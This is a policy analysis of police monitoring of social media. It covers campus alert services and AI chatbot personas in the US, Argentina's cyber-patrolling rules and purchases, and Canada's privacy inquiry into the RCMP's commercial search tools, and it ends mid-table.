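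Even with a precision of 1%, the service could still be useful, because an officer can dismiss a harmless tweet in seconds and reading 100 of them to find one suicidal student would be worthwhile. But the colleges could point to very few such students. The police chief at North Central Texas College knew of only one alert about a potentially troubling situation, and her officers already knew about the student, who was in no immediate danger. At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), the chancellor and the former campus police chief said in 2020 that they knew of no case in which the service had helped to prevent violence. Some successes may have stayed private, since colleges have good reason not to publicise a student's crisis.

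An officer's reading of a few sentences can also have grave consequences. A former college football player spent months in jail after campus police received an alert about his posts, though that doesn't settle whether he was dangerous.

The service's customers also included the school district in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in May 2022. This is weak evidence that the service missed a warning. The customer list goes back to 2015, so the service may not have been running there at the time, and the gunman may not have posted anything it could read.

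### Monitoring student protests

The documents show that several colleges used Social Sentinel to follow protests. Police at Kennesaw State University in Georgia did so at least three times in 2017. Before a town hall meeting with a US senator, an analyst entered information about demonstrators and protest groups and tracked their posts for days. UNC police used the service during protests against a Confederate statue in 2018. The Dallas Morning News received no records showing that UNC had used it for anything else.

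The company has long said that its service could not monitor protests. J.P. Guilbault, chief executive of Navigate360, which bought Social Sentinel in 2020, told the newspaper that the word "protest" was "not even in our engines". That may be true of the AI that sorts posts, but customers could add their own search terms and, in some cases, lists of accounts. Before the takeover, the company's representatives had promoted the service for "forestalling" protests and sent colleges a paper on using it to gather intelligence about crowds. Guilbault would not comment on that period, and Navigate360 called the investigation inaccurate, speculative and outdated.

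### Overwatch and its invented people

Massive Blue, a New York company, sells police a more active product called Overwatch, which uses AI personas with invented life stories to talk to suspects online. 404 Media and Wired reported on it in April 2025, using contracts, internal documents and messages from police departments. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here (Lock and Code S06E09)* (2025) describes two of the company's examples. "Heidi" is a lonely, divorced activist aged 36, and "Jason" is a shy teenager who likes anime and whose parents came from Ecuador. According to Liberty Nation's summary of Wired's report, others include a 14-year-old boy for child-trafficking cases, a pimp, a "college protestor" and an "external recruiter for protests".

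The sheriff's office in Pinal County, Arizona, bought round-the-clock monitoring and up to 50 personas in three categories of investigation. Liberty Nation reports that this cost $360,000, which the state's public safety department paid from a grant to prevent human trafficking. Criminal Legal News reports a cost of nearly half a million dollars. The lower figure is probably more accurate because it comes from Wired's account of the contract.

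Pinal County (2024) described the deal in an August board agenda as an agreement to deliver "various crime leads". Leads are easier to produce than convictions and may turn out to be worthless. After six months, according to Criminal Legal News, Overwatch had led to no arrests in the county and had produced one lead, in an arson case. This was a poor result, though not a final one, because trafficking investigations can take longer than six months.

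Massive Blue would not say how many arrests its product had led to, or which departments used it. Its founder said that disclosing proprietary information could jeopardise investigations and endanger victims. Publishing a total number of arrests would not expose anyone, though these risks are a good reason to keep a persona's name secret. *Massive Blue (Pinal County)* reports that the county rejected Koebler's request for the product's training materials and presentations.

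KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026) covered a company offering AI personas to police departments across the country. No later arrest figures from Pinal County appear to be public, so the evidence for Overwatch is still one lead and the vendor's assurances.

### When the police join the conversation

Geofeedia and Social Sentinel copied what people had already chosen to write, whereas a persona prompts people to write more. Suppose a persona joined the forum where the angry swimmer threatened to burn down the town hall, and offered to help him. He might answer that he was joking, which would clear him more convincingly than any classifier could. Or he might play along, giving the police a second, more alarming message that he would never have written without the offer.

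The best argument for personas is that conversations can provide evidence of intent, which posts usually lack. Police officers have long posed as children online to catch adults who try to meet them. An adult who agrees on a time and place to meet a supposed 14-year-old has revealed far more than a keyword search could. Software can hold many such conversations at once, so officers don't have to spend their days on them.

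Police risk creating some of the crimes they detect. In American law, entrapment generally means that officers induced a person to commit a crime that he or she was not already disposed to commit. Officers may offer an opportunity to commit a crime. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents posing as several invented organisations wrote to a man for 26 months before he ordered illegal pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to break the law before the agents first contacted him. The letters took officials years of work, but software could keep up a similar correspondence with thousands of people at little cost.

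Arizona makes the entrapment defence harder to use by requiring defendants to prove that the idea for the crime came from the police, that the police urged them to commit it and that they were not predisposed to do so. A persona's first messages would be essential evidence because they show who raised the subject.

Entrapment law also doesn't protect people who are never charged. A persona posing as a protest recruiter could draw students into a demonstration, learn their names and influence the group's decisions without anyone committing a crime. Data-Smart City Solutions cites *Handschu v. Special Services Division*, a New York case filed in 1971, in which a federal court distinguished gathering public information from trying to deceive protesters into committing crimes, which it said violated their freedom of speech.

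To judge what a persona did, a court would need more than screenshots of the incriminating messages. At a minimum, police should keep:

- the whole conversation, with times and any deleted messages
- the persona's instructions and the name of the officer who approved them
- the version of the software
- conversations in which other people refused to commit a crime

The refusals show how hard the persona pushed, and an evaluator needs them to calculate precision. Investigators can't recreate a lost conversation by running the software again, because a language model may answer the same message differently each time. A human officer, unlike the software, can testify about why he or she asked a question.

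Prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence in its favour, but they may struggle to do so if a private company holds the records and treats the software's instructions as a trade secret. Records can also be missing when officers run false accounts themselves, as happened in Boston. When software writes the messages, there is a further risk that no officer reads most of what it says on the police's behalf.

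### What the platforms' bans changed

Geofeedia depended on direct data feeds from the platforms. Twitter supplied most of the posts, including 1,195 of Boston's roughly 1,900 alerts. In the autumn of 2016, the ACLU of Northern California published records showing that the company marketed itself to police as a way to track activists. Twitter, Facebook and Instagram then cut off or restricted its access, and within about a month Geofeedia laid off more than half its staff. Two competitors, Snaptrends and Media Sonar, also lost access to the feeds. In 2017, Facebook and Instagram banned all users of their feeds from using the data for surveillance.

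The bans did more to stop particular companies than to stop monitoring. A former employee told The Dallas Morning News that Social Sentinel's executives stopped selling to local police after the revelations, when they realised that police had used the company's service to monitor Black Lives Matter protesters. But the company continued to sell to colleges. A state agency with a Geofeedia contract had previously monitored abortion protests for UNC police. In November 2016, the university signed its own contract with Social Sentinel.

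Other products relied less on the platforms' permission. When Boston police invited bids for a $1.4 million replacement in 2016, one company offered to combine tweets with mobile phone data to work out a person's "patterns of life", and another advertised "covert collection capabilities" and access to "private content". The department dropped the plan after public opposition. By 2019, Social Sentinel offered to scan students' university email, which is more intrusive than reading their tweets. These products might have appeared anyway, but the bans gave vendors a reason to look for data elsewhere.

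A platform also can't easily tell an officer with an ordinary account from any other reader. Snaptrends and Geofeedia had already offered police fake profiles, often with provocative pictures of women, to attract suspects as friends or followers. An AI persona can attract suspects in the same way and keep the conversation going. Cutting off a data feed does not stop the persona, so the platform has to find and remove its account.

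### Approval, logs and deletion

Some local governments require public approval before police acquire such tools. According to Eledroos and Crockford, Seattle and Santa Clara County, California, adopted ordinances based on ACLU models, and the mayor of Somerville, Massachusetts, established a similar policy. Santa Clara County also requires a written policy for each technology, covering who may use it, how long the agency keeps the data and how it deletes them. Boston's council adopted a surveillance ordinance in 2021.

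ACLU's *Boston Police Used Social Media Surveillance for Years Without Informing City Council* reports that Boston police never told councillors about Geofeedia's monitoring software. Each of the department's three contracts cost less than $10,000, the level at which it would have had to invite public bids. In April 2015, the intelligence centre's director asked Geofeedia to stay below that sum because bidding would delay the process and "create additional risks". A rule requiring approval for every surveillance tool, whatever its price, would have stopped the department from avoiding scrutiny by keeping its contracts small.

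But a vote is a weak safeguard if the people voting can't find out what they are buying. Pinal County's elected supervisors asked about Overwatch and, according to Criminal Legal News, got an answer about as vague as the one the company gave journalists. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, told Data-Smart City Solutions that a review board should ask whether a tool works, whether anyone has tested it on a large scale and whether the testers were independent. None of the three products came with public evidence to answer those questions.

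Rules on logs and deletion have more gaps. A federal regulation on shared criminal intelligence databases requires agencies to record whom they give information to and why, and to delete or revalidate each entry within five years. It applies to files on suspects, so it may not cover a search that only produces email alerts. Social Sentinel suggested that the University of North Texas adopt a rule against monitoring protests unless they threatened public safety, but there is no sign that the university did. None of the colleges that answered The Dallas Morning News had rules specifically for the service.

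Purchasing rules also don't cover monitoring through false accounts, which officers can open for free. Eledroos and Crockford instead propose limiting what police may collect, whatever tool they use. Under their proposal, Boston police would need to suspect someone of a specific crime before collecting information about that person, with exceptions for cases such as missing people. This would have prevented nearly all the alerts about Arabic words, but it would also rule out most searches for attackers whom the police do not yet suspect.

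## Cyber patrolling in Argentina

Argentina has published several sets of rules for cyber patrolling since 2018, whereas Boston police worked on social media policies for more than four years without finishing them. Argentine governments have repeatedly replaced or repealed their rules, which are unusually detailed about what federal police may do online. There is much less evidence about what the police actually do online and what it achieves.

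### From the 2018 instruction to the 2024 protocol

In July 2018, under President Mauricio Macri, Argentina's security secretariat told federal cybercrime investigators to look for certain offences on sites open to the public, including the dark web. These included illegal gun sales, stolen goods, drug offences, human trafficking and the sexual harassment of children. Officers had to report what they found to prosecutors or a court, and could not stockpile the information they gathered along the way.

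During the pandemic, a government of a different party replaced this instruction with the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 144/2020* (2020), which limited patrols to offences that mattered during the health emergency. Officers could look for fake medicines, attacks on hospital computers and breaches of quarantine. The ministry could add a few other crimes, such as trafficking, terrorism and child abuse, if they affected the emergency. The protocol would expire when the emergency ended.

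The same government repealed the protocol in 2022 because, according to Amnesty International, it had been a response to the pandemic. The repeal did not clearly make patrolling illegal, since the ministry had described patrolling in 2020 as part of the police's ordinary duty to prevent crime.

President Javier Milei took office in December 2023, and his government filled the gap the following May with the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 428/2024* (2024). The minister who signed it, Patricia Bullrich, had also been in charge of the ministry in 2018. The 2024 protocol kept some of the safeguards from 2020 and dropped others:

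| Subject | 2020 protocol | 2024 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | A closed list | A list that ends with any other offence |
| Online protest | Never a sign of crime | No specific rule, but patrols may not interfere with free expression |
| Political activity | No monitoring of protest, dissent or associations | No collecting data on people solely for their political opinions |
| Intelligence units | Barred from taking part | No specific rule |
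| Material that leads to no court case | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Figures for publication | Cases, people, duration, sites, tools and methods | Cases and people |
| Review | An advisory board that meets at least every two months | The ministry itself |
| Duration | The health emergency | No end date |

The 2020 advisory board was not fully independent. The ministry's chief of advisers chaired it and ministry officials sat on it, but the ministry also had to invite the head of the freedom of information agency and representatives of Congress, the courts and the ombudsmen. These outsiders could at least have asked difficult questions every two months. The 2024 protocol lets the ministry bring outside experts into teams that update the rules, but does not assign anyone outside the ministry to check whether police follow them.

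The 2020 protocol also had a serious gap because its list did not include ordinary threats. An officer on patrol had no clear authority to look for someone planning to burn down a town hall or attack a school, unless the plan amounted to terrorism. The 2024 protocol expressly covers threats.

### "Any other offence"

The 2024 list has 17 entries. The first 14 are kinds of offence, including drug dealing, terrorism and cruelty to animals. The 15th adds "any other offence of which news can be obtained through cyberspace", and the last two cover searches for wanted and missing people.

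This clause makes the 14 entries before it only examples. Almost any crime can leave a trace online, so an officer could justify nearly any search of public posts by naming an offence that might turn up. The clause also makes it almost impossible to test whether patrolling is necessary, because an evaluator would have to assess whether patrols help to stop crime in general rather than a specific crime such as illegal gun sales.

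The clause matters most for protests. In December 2023, Milei's government issued what critics call the "anti-picket" protocol, which treats blocking a road during a demonstration as a crime in progress. It allows federal forces to intervene without a court order and identify the "instigators". Under the 2024 clause, police could therefore argue that a post is a trace of an offence if it calls people to a march that will fill an avenue. The 2020 protocol would have ruled out this argument. A defendant today would have to rely on the general protection of free expression and on a rule that police should not refer ordinary internet behaviour to the courts if it shows no intention to break the law.

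It is unclear whether the clause was new. The preamble to the 2024 resolution quotes the 2018 list as ending with money laundering "or any crime", but the 2020 resolution quotes the same passage without those words.

The ministry has not always relied on the open-ended clause. El Cronista's *Alerta estafas* reported that Resolution 1330/2024 added unauthorised financial dealing in crypto assets to the patrolled offences. If such dealing was already a crime, the clause covered it, so the addition probably served to set a priority or warn fraudsters.

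### The AI unit and the government's case for it

Two months after issuing the protocol, the government created an Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security. The Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024) gives it a broad set of functions:

- patrolling open social networks, apps, websites and the dark web
- analysing social media to detect threats, follow criminal groups or "foresee disturbances"
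- building profiles of suspects from large amounts of data
- predicting crimes from records of past ones
- recognising faces on security cameras in real time
- patrolling with drones and defusing explosives with robots

The government argues in the resolution that AI can "significantly improve" the work of the police and help them respond to threats "faster and with greater precision". It names the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Israel, France, Singapore and India as pioneers, but cites no results from any of them. The American and British records are mixed at best, with failures before the Capitol attack in the United States and the 2024 riots in the United Kingdom.

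The case for patrolling itself is stronger. In the 2024 protocol, the ministry argues that online crime has no geographical limits, can happen quickly and generally carries less risk for the criminal. Patrolling also suits many of the listed offences much better than it suits threats. An advert for an unlicensed gun is itself evidence of a crime, whereas an officer who finds an angry post has to guess whether the writer meant it. Such an advert may also go unreported, because the buyer and the seller both want the sale.

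The AI unit, however, seems to have existed largely on paper. The resolution that created it provided no money. The head of the ministry's cybercrime directorate was to lead it, with staff from the federal forces. When Amnesty International asked about the unit in May 2025, the ministry replied that it was still drafting the internal rules and carrying out a "strategic evaluation" of how to organise it.

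In February 2026, a year and a half after the unit's creation, the ministry said in response to a second request that four of the five federal forces "have no active systems or records relating to" the unit. The four are the Gendarmerie, the Naval Prefecture (the coast guard), the Airport Security Police and the Prison Service.

This is good evidence that the unit was not running a monitoring system across the federal forces, but it doesn't rule out that Argentina was using AI to monitor social media. The reply did not cover the fifth force, the Federal Police, which has the clearest legal power to patrol. The unit belongs to a directorate inside the ministry, which could hold software that the forces do not. A force could also truthfully deny having systems connected with the unit while using a similar program under another name.

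### Patrolling without a judge

In June 2025, the government rewrote the statute of the Federal Police through Decree 383/2025. The new statute lets the force carry out crime prevention on open social media, public websites and other open sources "without the need for judicial authorization". Congress did not debate it, because an earlier law had given the president special powers to reorganise parts of the state.

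Like the decree, the previous government's 2020 resolution held that preventive patrols needed no judge. But the decree gives patrolling a firmer legal basis, because a new minister can cancel a ministerial resolution, as happened in 2020 and 2022, while cancelling this power would take another decree or a law. The decree leaves the limits on patrols to guidelines from the authorities.

Javier Pallero, an internet policy analyst, thinks the practice is illegal with or without such rules. In La Nación's *Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich* (2024), he argues that watching particular people or conduct is intelligence work, which requires a judge's supervision and suspicion of a specific crime. In his view, collecting information first and then looking for crimes in it violates the constitution.

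The best reply comes from the Ministerio de Seguridad under the previous government. Its 2020 resolution distinguished three kinds of work:

1. Prevention: police look for possible crimes in public places, online or offline, and inform a prosecutor or judge when they find one.
2. Criminal investigation: police gather evidence about a suspected crime under the direction of a judge or prosecutor.
3. Criminal intelligence: separate units analyse crime under the national intelligence law.

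On this view, an officer reading a public forum is like an officer walking down a street, though the comparison weakens once software stores the posts and links them to names.

The current ministry has also blurred the distinction between crime prevention and intelligence. In June 2025, it refused to answer Amnesty International's questions about social media monitoring because the intelligence law makes the activities of the national intelligence system confidential. That secrecy should not cover ordinary crime prevention, and if patrolling is instead intelligence work, Pallero's objection is harder to dismiss.

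Secrecy has since become stricter. Decree 941/2025, issued in December 2025, makes all national intelligence activity covert by definition. It also tasks a Federal Cyberintelligence Agency with producing intelligence on "actors, events, risks, opportunities, and threats" in cyberspace, a description broad enough to include many lawful activities.

### False identities and posts by children

Patrolling officers may read only what is open to the public. Going further under a false name requires a different procedure. In July 2025, through Resolution 828/2025, the Ministerio de Seguridad Nacional (2025) approved a protocol for digital undercover agents and "revealing agents". A revealing agent might pose as a buyer of drugs or guns to expose the seller. The 2024 patrol protocol already required court permission to use a revealing agent.

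According to Amnesty International, the protocol sets out how to create, protect and eliminate a false identity. Officials write a biography, register it under a unique code and classify the file. They can ask the national registry of persons for matching documents. The forces and a joint cyber centre build a stock of registered "avatars" for agents, who need regular certification.

Registering avatars is better than the practice in Boston, where analysts do not have to document their continuing use of a false account. A register lets a judge find out which officer was behind an avatar. But it also makes it easier to create many avatars, and a judge who sees only the one used in a particular case cannot tell what the others are doing. The protocol is for human officers, whereas American police have been sold personas run by AI.

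The rules on children changed a year later. Under the 2024 protocol, officers who knew or suspected they were looking at a minor's posts had to stop and record the fact, unless the minor's own life was in danger. Read literally, this rule required an officer who came across a 15-year-old's plan to shoot classmates to stop looking.

Resolution 725/2026, published on July 29, 2026, corrected this. As El Litoral's *Ciberseguridad* (2026) explains, officers must still stop in most cases, and still need a judge's permission to process minors' posts or sensitive data. But they may now continue in any of these situations:

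- There is a risk to someone's life or physical safety.
- A young person may be about to harm themselves.
- A crime is happening at that moment.
- There are signs of a violent attack on a school or another public place.

The ministry justified the change by pointing to threats of mass violence against schools on public social media, which it said might require action before a judge could respond. This is a reasonable argument for an exception, but it does not show that patrolling protects schools. For that, the ministry would have to identify threats that officers found before a pupil, parent or teacher reported them, and show that the danger was real. Most of the foiled American school attacks that the U.S. Secret Service studied came to light because someone who knew of the threat spoke up.

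The new exception will also produce false alarms. Teenagers make many threats that they do not mean, and "signs" of an attack is a low threshold. An officer who is afraid of missing a real attacker has a strong reason to keep reading. Recording how often officers used each exception and what they found would be a sensible check.

### What the ministry bought

The AI unit had no budget of its own, but the ministry did buy technology. Amnesty International examined five national purchases from 2024 and 2025:

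| Purchase | Date | Cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Compact drones | August and September 2024 | 551,685 |
| Nosis credit and business records | November 2024 | 17,864 |
| Maltego licence | October 2025 | 239,013 |
| Clearview AI facial recognition | October 2025 | 33,500 |
| Drone control stations | December 2025 | 391,325 |

Together they cost about $1.2 million, a figure widely quoted in news coverage of the study. But drones and their control stations account for about three-quarters of it. Maltego, the only one of the five meant mainly for searching social media and other open sources, accounts for about a fifth.

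The ministry bought the Maltego licence without competitive bidding. The specifications required software that could draw on more than a hundred open sources, including social networks, the deep and dark web, contact details, cryptocurrency records and data about security breaches. The software also had to offer AI-assisted real-time monitoring, analyse links between people, build profiles, manage evidence and connect to other intelligence and security systems.

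A detective could use these functions to investigate a fraud suspect, and an analyst could use them to map the organisers of a protest. The specifications show what the ministry wanted the software to do, but not how officers use it. They also required an audit function. If the ministry turned it on, there should be a record of who searched for whom, which an outside auditor could use to settle much of the argument over how the software is used.

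The other purchases make it easier to identify people. Clearview AI compares a photograph with more than 70 billion facial images it has collected from the public web. The ministry said it wanted to identify a person "instantly" from a picture. Nosis sells credit, business and property records, so it could add financial details to a name found online. Amnesty International found no evidence of how the national forces use Clearview or under what rules. The city of Buenos Aires bought the same service in November 2025 but told Amnesty that it was not using it, because court orders had suspended facial recognition there.

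### Counting results

The 2024 protocol requires the ministry to regularly publish the number of cases and people involved in its preventive work. The federal forces must also send the cybercrime directorate a monthly report on the complaints they filed, identifying every court case that began with a patrol. The ministry could use these reports to track whether each case ended in a dismissal, an acquittal or a conviction.

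These records would still leave out most of the people affected. Officers file a complaint when they decide that a post may be criminal, so a count of complaints excludes everyone whose posts they read and set aside. The protocol requires police to destroy that material, which protects privacy but removes the evidence needed to calculate precision. Police could solve this by recording, without names, how many posts they examined, how many they discarded and why.

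The public can report crimes on the ministry's telephone line, 134, and the protocol already uses these reports to help set priorities for patrols. Officials could estimate what patrolling adds by recording whether a call or a patrol first alerted them to each case. Patrols might uncover many additional illegal sales, but few threats beyond those that frightened recipients already report.

In 2025, the ministry invoked intelligence secrecy to withhold information on how it monitors social media, what tools it uses and what agreements it has with companies. Disclosing some of this might help criminals, but publishing the total number of complaints or convictions would not. It is unclear how many arrests or convictions the patrols have led to, or how many people faced charges over posts that turned out to be jokes or political insults.

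Noticias del 6 (2026) reports that Resolution 231/2026 started a federal plan against online fraud for 2026 and 2027. The cybercrime directorate, which leads the AI unit and helped to buy Maltego, coordinates the plan and so has another reason to search the web. Fraud would be a good test of patrolling, because investigators can count the fake shops they close and the money victims get back.

In September 2026, the government created a separate cybercrime programme that allows the use of AI to prevent, detect and investigate crimes. *Con la economía estallada, el gobierno acelera el ciberespionaje* (Murano, 2026), a hostile commentary in the news outlet El Destape, describes the programme as an instrument of social control before the 2027 presidential election. The timing may justify suspicion, but it isn't evidence of how officials will use the programme.

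### A mistaken identity that did not involve the police

Murano cites the case of Flavia Broffoni, an Argentine political scientist and activist, as an example of the danger. The case is alarming, but it does not involve Argentine cyber patrols.

In August 2026, a video spread in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, with claims that a woman in it had taken part in incidents involving Moroccan migrants and the security forces. El Chubut's *Una IA confundió a una chubutense con una mujer de Ceuta* (2026) reports that a user gave a picture of the woman's face to an AI tool connected with Google's search engine. The tool identified her as Broffoni, who was in Epuyén, in southern Argentina, more than 10,000 kilometres away. A screenshot of the answer spread through social networks and messaging groups, and Broffoni received threats of violence and death.

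Another user eventually pointed out the mistake publicly, and Broffoni's name disappeared from the post. Google said it could not verify the result from a screenshot without a direct link. Nothing in this account suggests that police in either country searched for her or acted on the result.

The case is still relevant to the Clearview purchase because an officer who searches for a face from a video can get a wrong name, just as a private user can, and a police file is harder to correct than a public post. The ministry told Amnesty International in 2025 that the Federal Police used facial recognition only in investigations authorised by a court, and that a specialist treated the software's result as one indication among others. The specialist's review is a useful safeguard if it includes looking for independent evidence, such as where the person was that day, which settled the question in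 Broffoni's case.

### Who feels watched

Amnesty's August 2026 study is the most detailed account of the new powers. It covers the two years from December 2023 and is based on the rules, 11 purchases by the national and city governments, four freedom of information requests and interviews with 21 people.

Each method has limits, most of which the study acknowledges. Secret purchases do not appear in the public records, so the government may own more than the researchers found. The authorities answered all four requests, but most of the answers were partial. The organisation campaigns against mass surveillance, and its Argentine branch was one of the groups that the previous government consulted about the 2020 protocol, so it is not a neutral observer. Most of its documents come from the government, however, so this doesn't make them less reliable.

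The interviews took place between October and December 2025. The participants all lived in Buenos Aires and included journalists, activists, pensioners who march to Congress every week, and four members of Amnesty International's own youth group. The researchers wanted to learn about people who had protested near Congress, so the participants were much more likely than other Argentines to feel watched. All of them felt watched, or at least believed that the authorities knew who they were.

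Some had changed their behaviour, including two migrants who had stopped going to protests for fear of losing their immigration status. They had reason to fear this, because the anti-picket protocol requires police to send the immigration authorities the details of temporary residents who block roads. A representative of a journalists' federation said some organisations had moved from WhatsApp to Signal or Telegram. Ana Tapia, one of the pensioners, said her group had changed its strategies but had not stopped its work.

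Much of this had little to do with cyber patrolling. The participants talked at length about drones, cameras and police officers filming them. One media worker said that surveillance felt abstract and that the risk of tear gas or a beating mattered more in deciding whether to attend a march. Several young people had posted less or closed their accounts, but mainly because other users had harassed or threatened them. Unlike the US experiment on surveillance warnings, interviews cannot separate these causes, and 21 people are too few to show how common any reaction is.

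Amnesty International sometimes makes stronger claims than the interviews support. In Buenos Aires Times' *Amnesty International slams rise of Argentina's 'surveillance state'* (2026), Amnesty researcher Matt Mahmoudi accuses the authorities of using online patrols to suppress dissent, discourage protest and persecute vulnerable groups. Two of the participants most worried about monitoring were more careful. One said she had no direct evidence of current surveillance, and the federation's representative said she could not say categorically that journalists were the target.

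The fear has a precedent. Before two international summits in Buenos Aires in 2017 and 2018, the federal intelligence agency compiled profiles of journalists, human rights defenders and organisations, as an investigation revealed after the change of government. The head of the city's press union told Amnesty International that officials had looked through the social media of everyone accredited to the 2018 summit to assess their politics. The case shows that Argentine officials have used public posts to sort people by their opinions, and that the public learned of it only after those officials had left office. But it involved an intelligence agency under a different president, so it doesn't show what police patrols do today.

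Similar practices exist elsewhere in the region. In September 2025, the special rapporteur for freedom of expression of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights published a report on digital surveillance. According to Amnesty International's summary, the rapporteur found that states increasingly use cyber patrolling and online profiling to monitor critics and, in some cases, to repress them. Governments had hired private companies to watch social media, classified users by their views of the government, and let security forces talk to people through fake profiles.

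These findings are regional and do not show that every government does all of these things. Argentina has rules for fake profiles, and it bought commercial search software a month after the report appeared. Classifying users by their views of the government would break Argentina's protocol if opinion were the only reason, but an officer who can name any offence will seldom have to admit that opinion was the only reason.

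## Canada's inquiry into police use of commercial search tools

Outsiders have had to judge the Argentine government's search software mostly from purchasing documents, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada spent more than three years questioning the national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), about similar software. The inquiry began with reporting by The Tyee, a Canadian news site, about an RCMP programme called Project Wide Awake. In November 2020, the member of parliament Charlie Angus complained to the Commissioner because he feared that the force was collecting data unlawfully and using the tools to target Indigenous people and protesters. The Office published its findings in *Investigation of the RCMP’s collection of open-source information under Project Wide Awake* (2024).

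### How the project grew

The RCMP launched Project Wide Awake in 2016, after a review of a 2014 shooting in Moncton, New Brunswick, in which a gunman killed three of its officers. The review found that the public had posted so much on social media during the attack that the force could not use the information effectively. It recommended better real-time monitoring.

The aims of the RCMP's web surveillance soon went beyond emergencies. Internal documents described a "proactive approach" that would "help detect and prevent a crime before it occurs", according to *RCMP's Web Surveillance Methods Blasted by Privacy Commissioner* (Carney, 2024). The RCMP later listed purposes including finding missing people, responding to disasters, watching for threats at protests and spotting "emerging trends" in a community.

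The Commissioner examined two tools in detail and collected information about two others:

| Tool | Intended customers | What it searched | RCMP use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Studio | Marketing departments | Social media | 2017 to about the end of 2021 |
| Babel X | Police and security agencies | Social media, forums, the dark web, location data and paid databases | From 2016, with 17 central licences by December 2021 |
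| Navigator | Police and corporate security staff | Social media and the dark web | Six divisions since at least 2015 |
| Web Identity Search Tool | Not stated | Facebook friends lists | One unit, for a limited time |

The Web Identity Search Tool could reconstruct a Facebook user's hidden friends list by searching other people's public lists for the user's name. It used only public information to do this, but the user had chosen to keep the list private. The RCMP said the unit that bought the tool never used it in a report.

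The Tyee (2020) reported that when the force invited bids for new monitoring software in 2020, its examples of sources included dark-web sites, World of Warcraft players, a parenting blog and Amazon reviews.

### What was behind Babel X

Babel X comes from the American company Babel Street. It works partly as an improved search engine that can translate search terms and look for images. A subscription also covers an archive that Babel Street keeps and databases that other companies sell. The Commissioner's report describes three of these suppliers without naming them:

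- **A dark-web database.** The company estimated that 60% of its data came from sources that required an account or some other authentication. Its licence warned customers that search results might include secret material that "may be illegal for Customer to access or possess".
- **A hacking intelligence service.** The RCMP's own description said it focused on "infiltrating and maintaining access to closed sources" where attackers make plans.
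- **A location app.** It recommended nearby places to its users. Its privacy policy promised that partners could use its location technology only to benefit people who had agreed to share their whereabouts.

The RCMP said officers could search location data only for posts whose authors had publicly broadcast where they were, but did not explain what counted as broadcasting. Such searches would be narrower than those possible with Webloc, the phone-tracking product that American immigration authorities bought.

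The RCMP called all of this "open source" information. Its definition covers anything that officers lawfully view or buy from "open or encrypted publicly available sources". The term is accurate for a forum that any visitor can read, even on the dark web, but misleading for a members-only forum that a company has infiltrated. The members of that forum did not make their messages public, and selling a copy to the police does not make them public either.

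The Commissioner's dividing line is also imprecise. The report treats sites that require a login as equivalent to sites whose owners ask search engines not to list them. But a site of the second kind can still be open to every visitor, so an agency should check for each condition separately.

### May police buy data that a vendor collected unlawfully?

Section 4 of Canada's Privacy Act allows federal bodies such as the RCMP to collect personal information only if it relates directly to their work. A separate law, PIPEDA, generally requires companies to get a person's consent to collect, use or disclose personal information, with an exception for narrow categories of "publicly available" data. The exception covers telephone directories that people can opt out of, but the Commissioner's office has found that it does not cover social media profiles. An officer may therefore be allowed to read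 a post that a company may not copy and sell without its author's consent.

The Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded that section 4 does not let police collect information from a vendor that gathered, used or disclosed it unlawfully. Otherwise, government bodies could pursue their goals while rewarding companies for unlawful practices. Police therefore have to find out how a vendor gets its data before they use it.

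The office first took this position over the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which collected its images without people's consent. The RCMP disagreed then too, but in May 2021 it promised "fulsome privacy assessments" of how its suppliers collect data. It later said it had meant only to check its own compliance with the Privacy Act. The Commissioner rejected this explanation because the dispute had been about a supplier's conduct.

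Section 4, as the report summarises it, does not mention suppliers, which is the weak point in the Commissioner's reading. The argument depends instead on the consequences of letting police ignore how a supplier behaved. The concern is serious because a police subscription pays for continued collection, unlike a single tip from an informant who may have broken a rule to get it. But the Commissioner can only make recommendations under the Privacy Act, so the report did not settle the legal question.

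The RCMP offered several other defences:

- **Officers did not collect anything from Babel X.** They found a post there, opened a separate window, searched for the original and copied that. The Commissioner replied that the information was nearly always the same and that the officers had used Babel X to find it. This is convincing. Going back to the original may produce better evidence for a court, but it does not undo the first search.
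- **The contracts required lawful conduct.** Babel Street had promised to follow Canadian privacy law, but its suppliers had promised only to obey "all applicable laws and regulations". Babel Street also refused liability for personal information in the data feeds.
- **Another department had said that contracts were enough.** In July 2023, Canada's industry department gave the RCMP this advice. A notice from the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets privacy policy for federal bodies, took effect the next month. It said institutions "must take care to ensure" that vendors had obtained personal information legally.
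- **The force could not investigate foreign companies.** It feared lawsuits if it demanded commercial secrets. The Commissioner answered that nobody was asking for a formal investigation or a forensic audit, only for enough information to judge the supplier's practices.

### What the Commissioner found

The RCMP had reviewed dozens of Babel X's data sources. Each review had a description of less than half a page, a link to the company's privacy policy and a yes-or-no checklist of what the policy contained. The form had a column for risks, but the RCMP identified none for any source. The dark-web database's privacy policy covered only the company's customers, such as the RCMP, and not the people whose messages the company collected.

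The RCMP's 72-page draft privacy assessment had similar gaps. It contained one line about collecting from the dark web and did not mention the paid databases. The RCMP had told investigators that it used the dark-web database, but later said it did not use any of the paid databases. Babel Street refused to describe its sources to the Commissioner, citing trade secrets and confidentiality agreements.

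The Commissioner reached three main conclusions:

1. Social Studio showed no sign of a breach. The force had trained its users and audited their work, and a sample of searches contained nothing outside its mandate.
2. The RCMP had not done enough to check Babel X and its suppliers, so the Commissioner could not conclude that its collection was lawful.
3. The force had broken the transparency rules in section 11 of the Privacy Act. Its public descriptions of the personal information it holds did not mention social media, the dark web or even the internet.

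The second conclusion is weaker than a finding that the RCMP bought unlawfully gathered data. The report also doesn't confirm Angus's fear that officers used Babel X to target protesters. Investigators received only limited information about how officers had used it.

The RCMP did not fully accept any of the four recommendations:

| Recommendation | RCMP response |
|---|---|
| Fix the weaknesses in the force's own Babel X assessment within 12 months | No commitment to the deadline; it wanted the Commissioner's comments on the assessment first |
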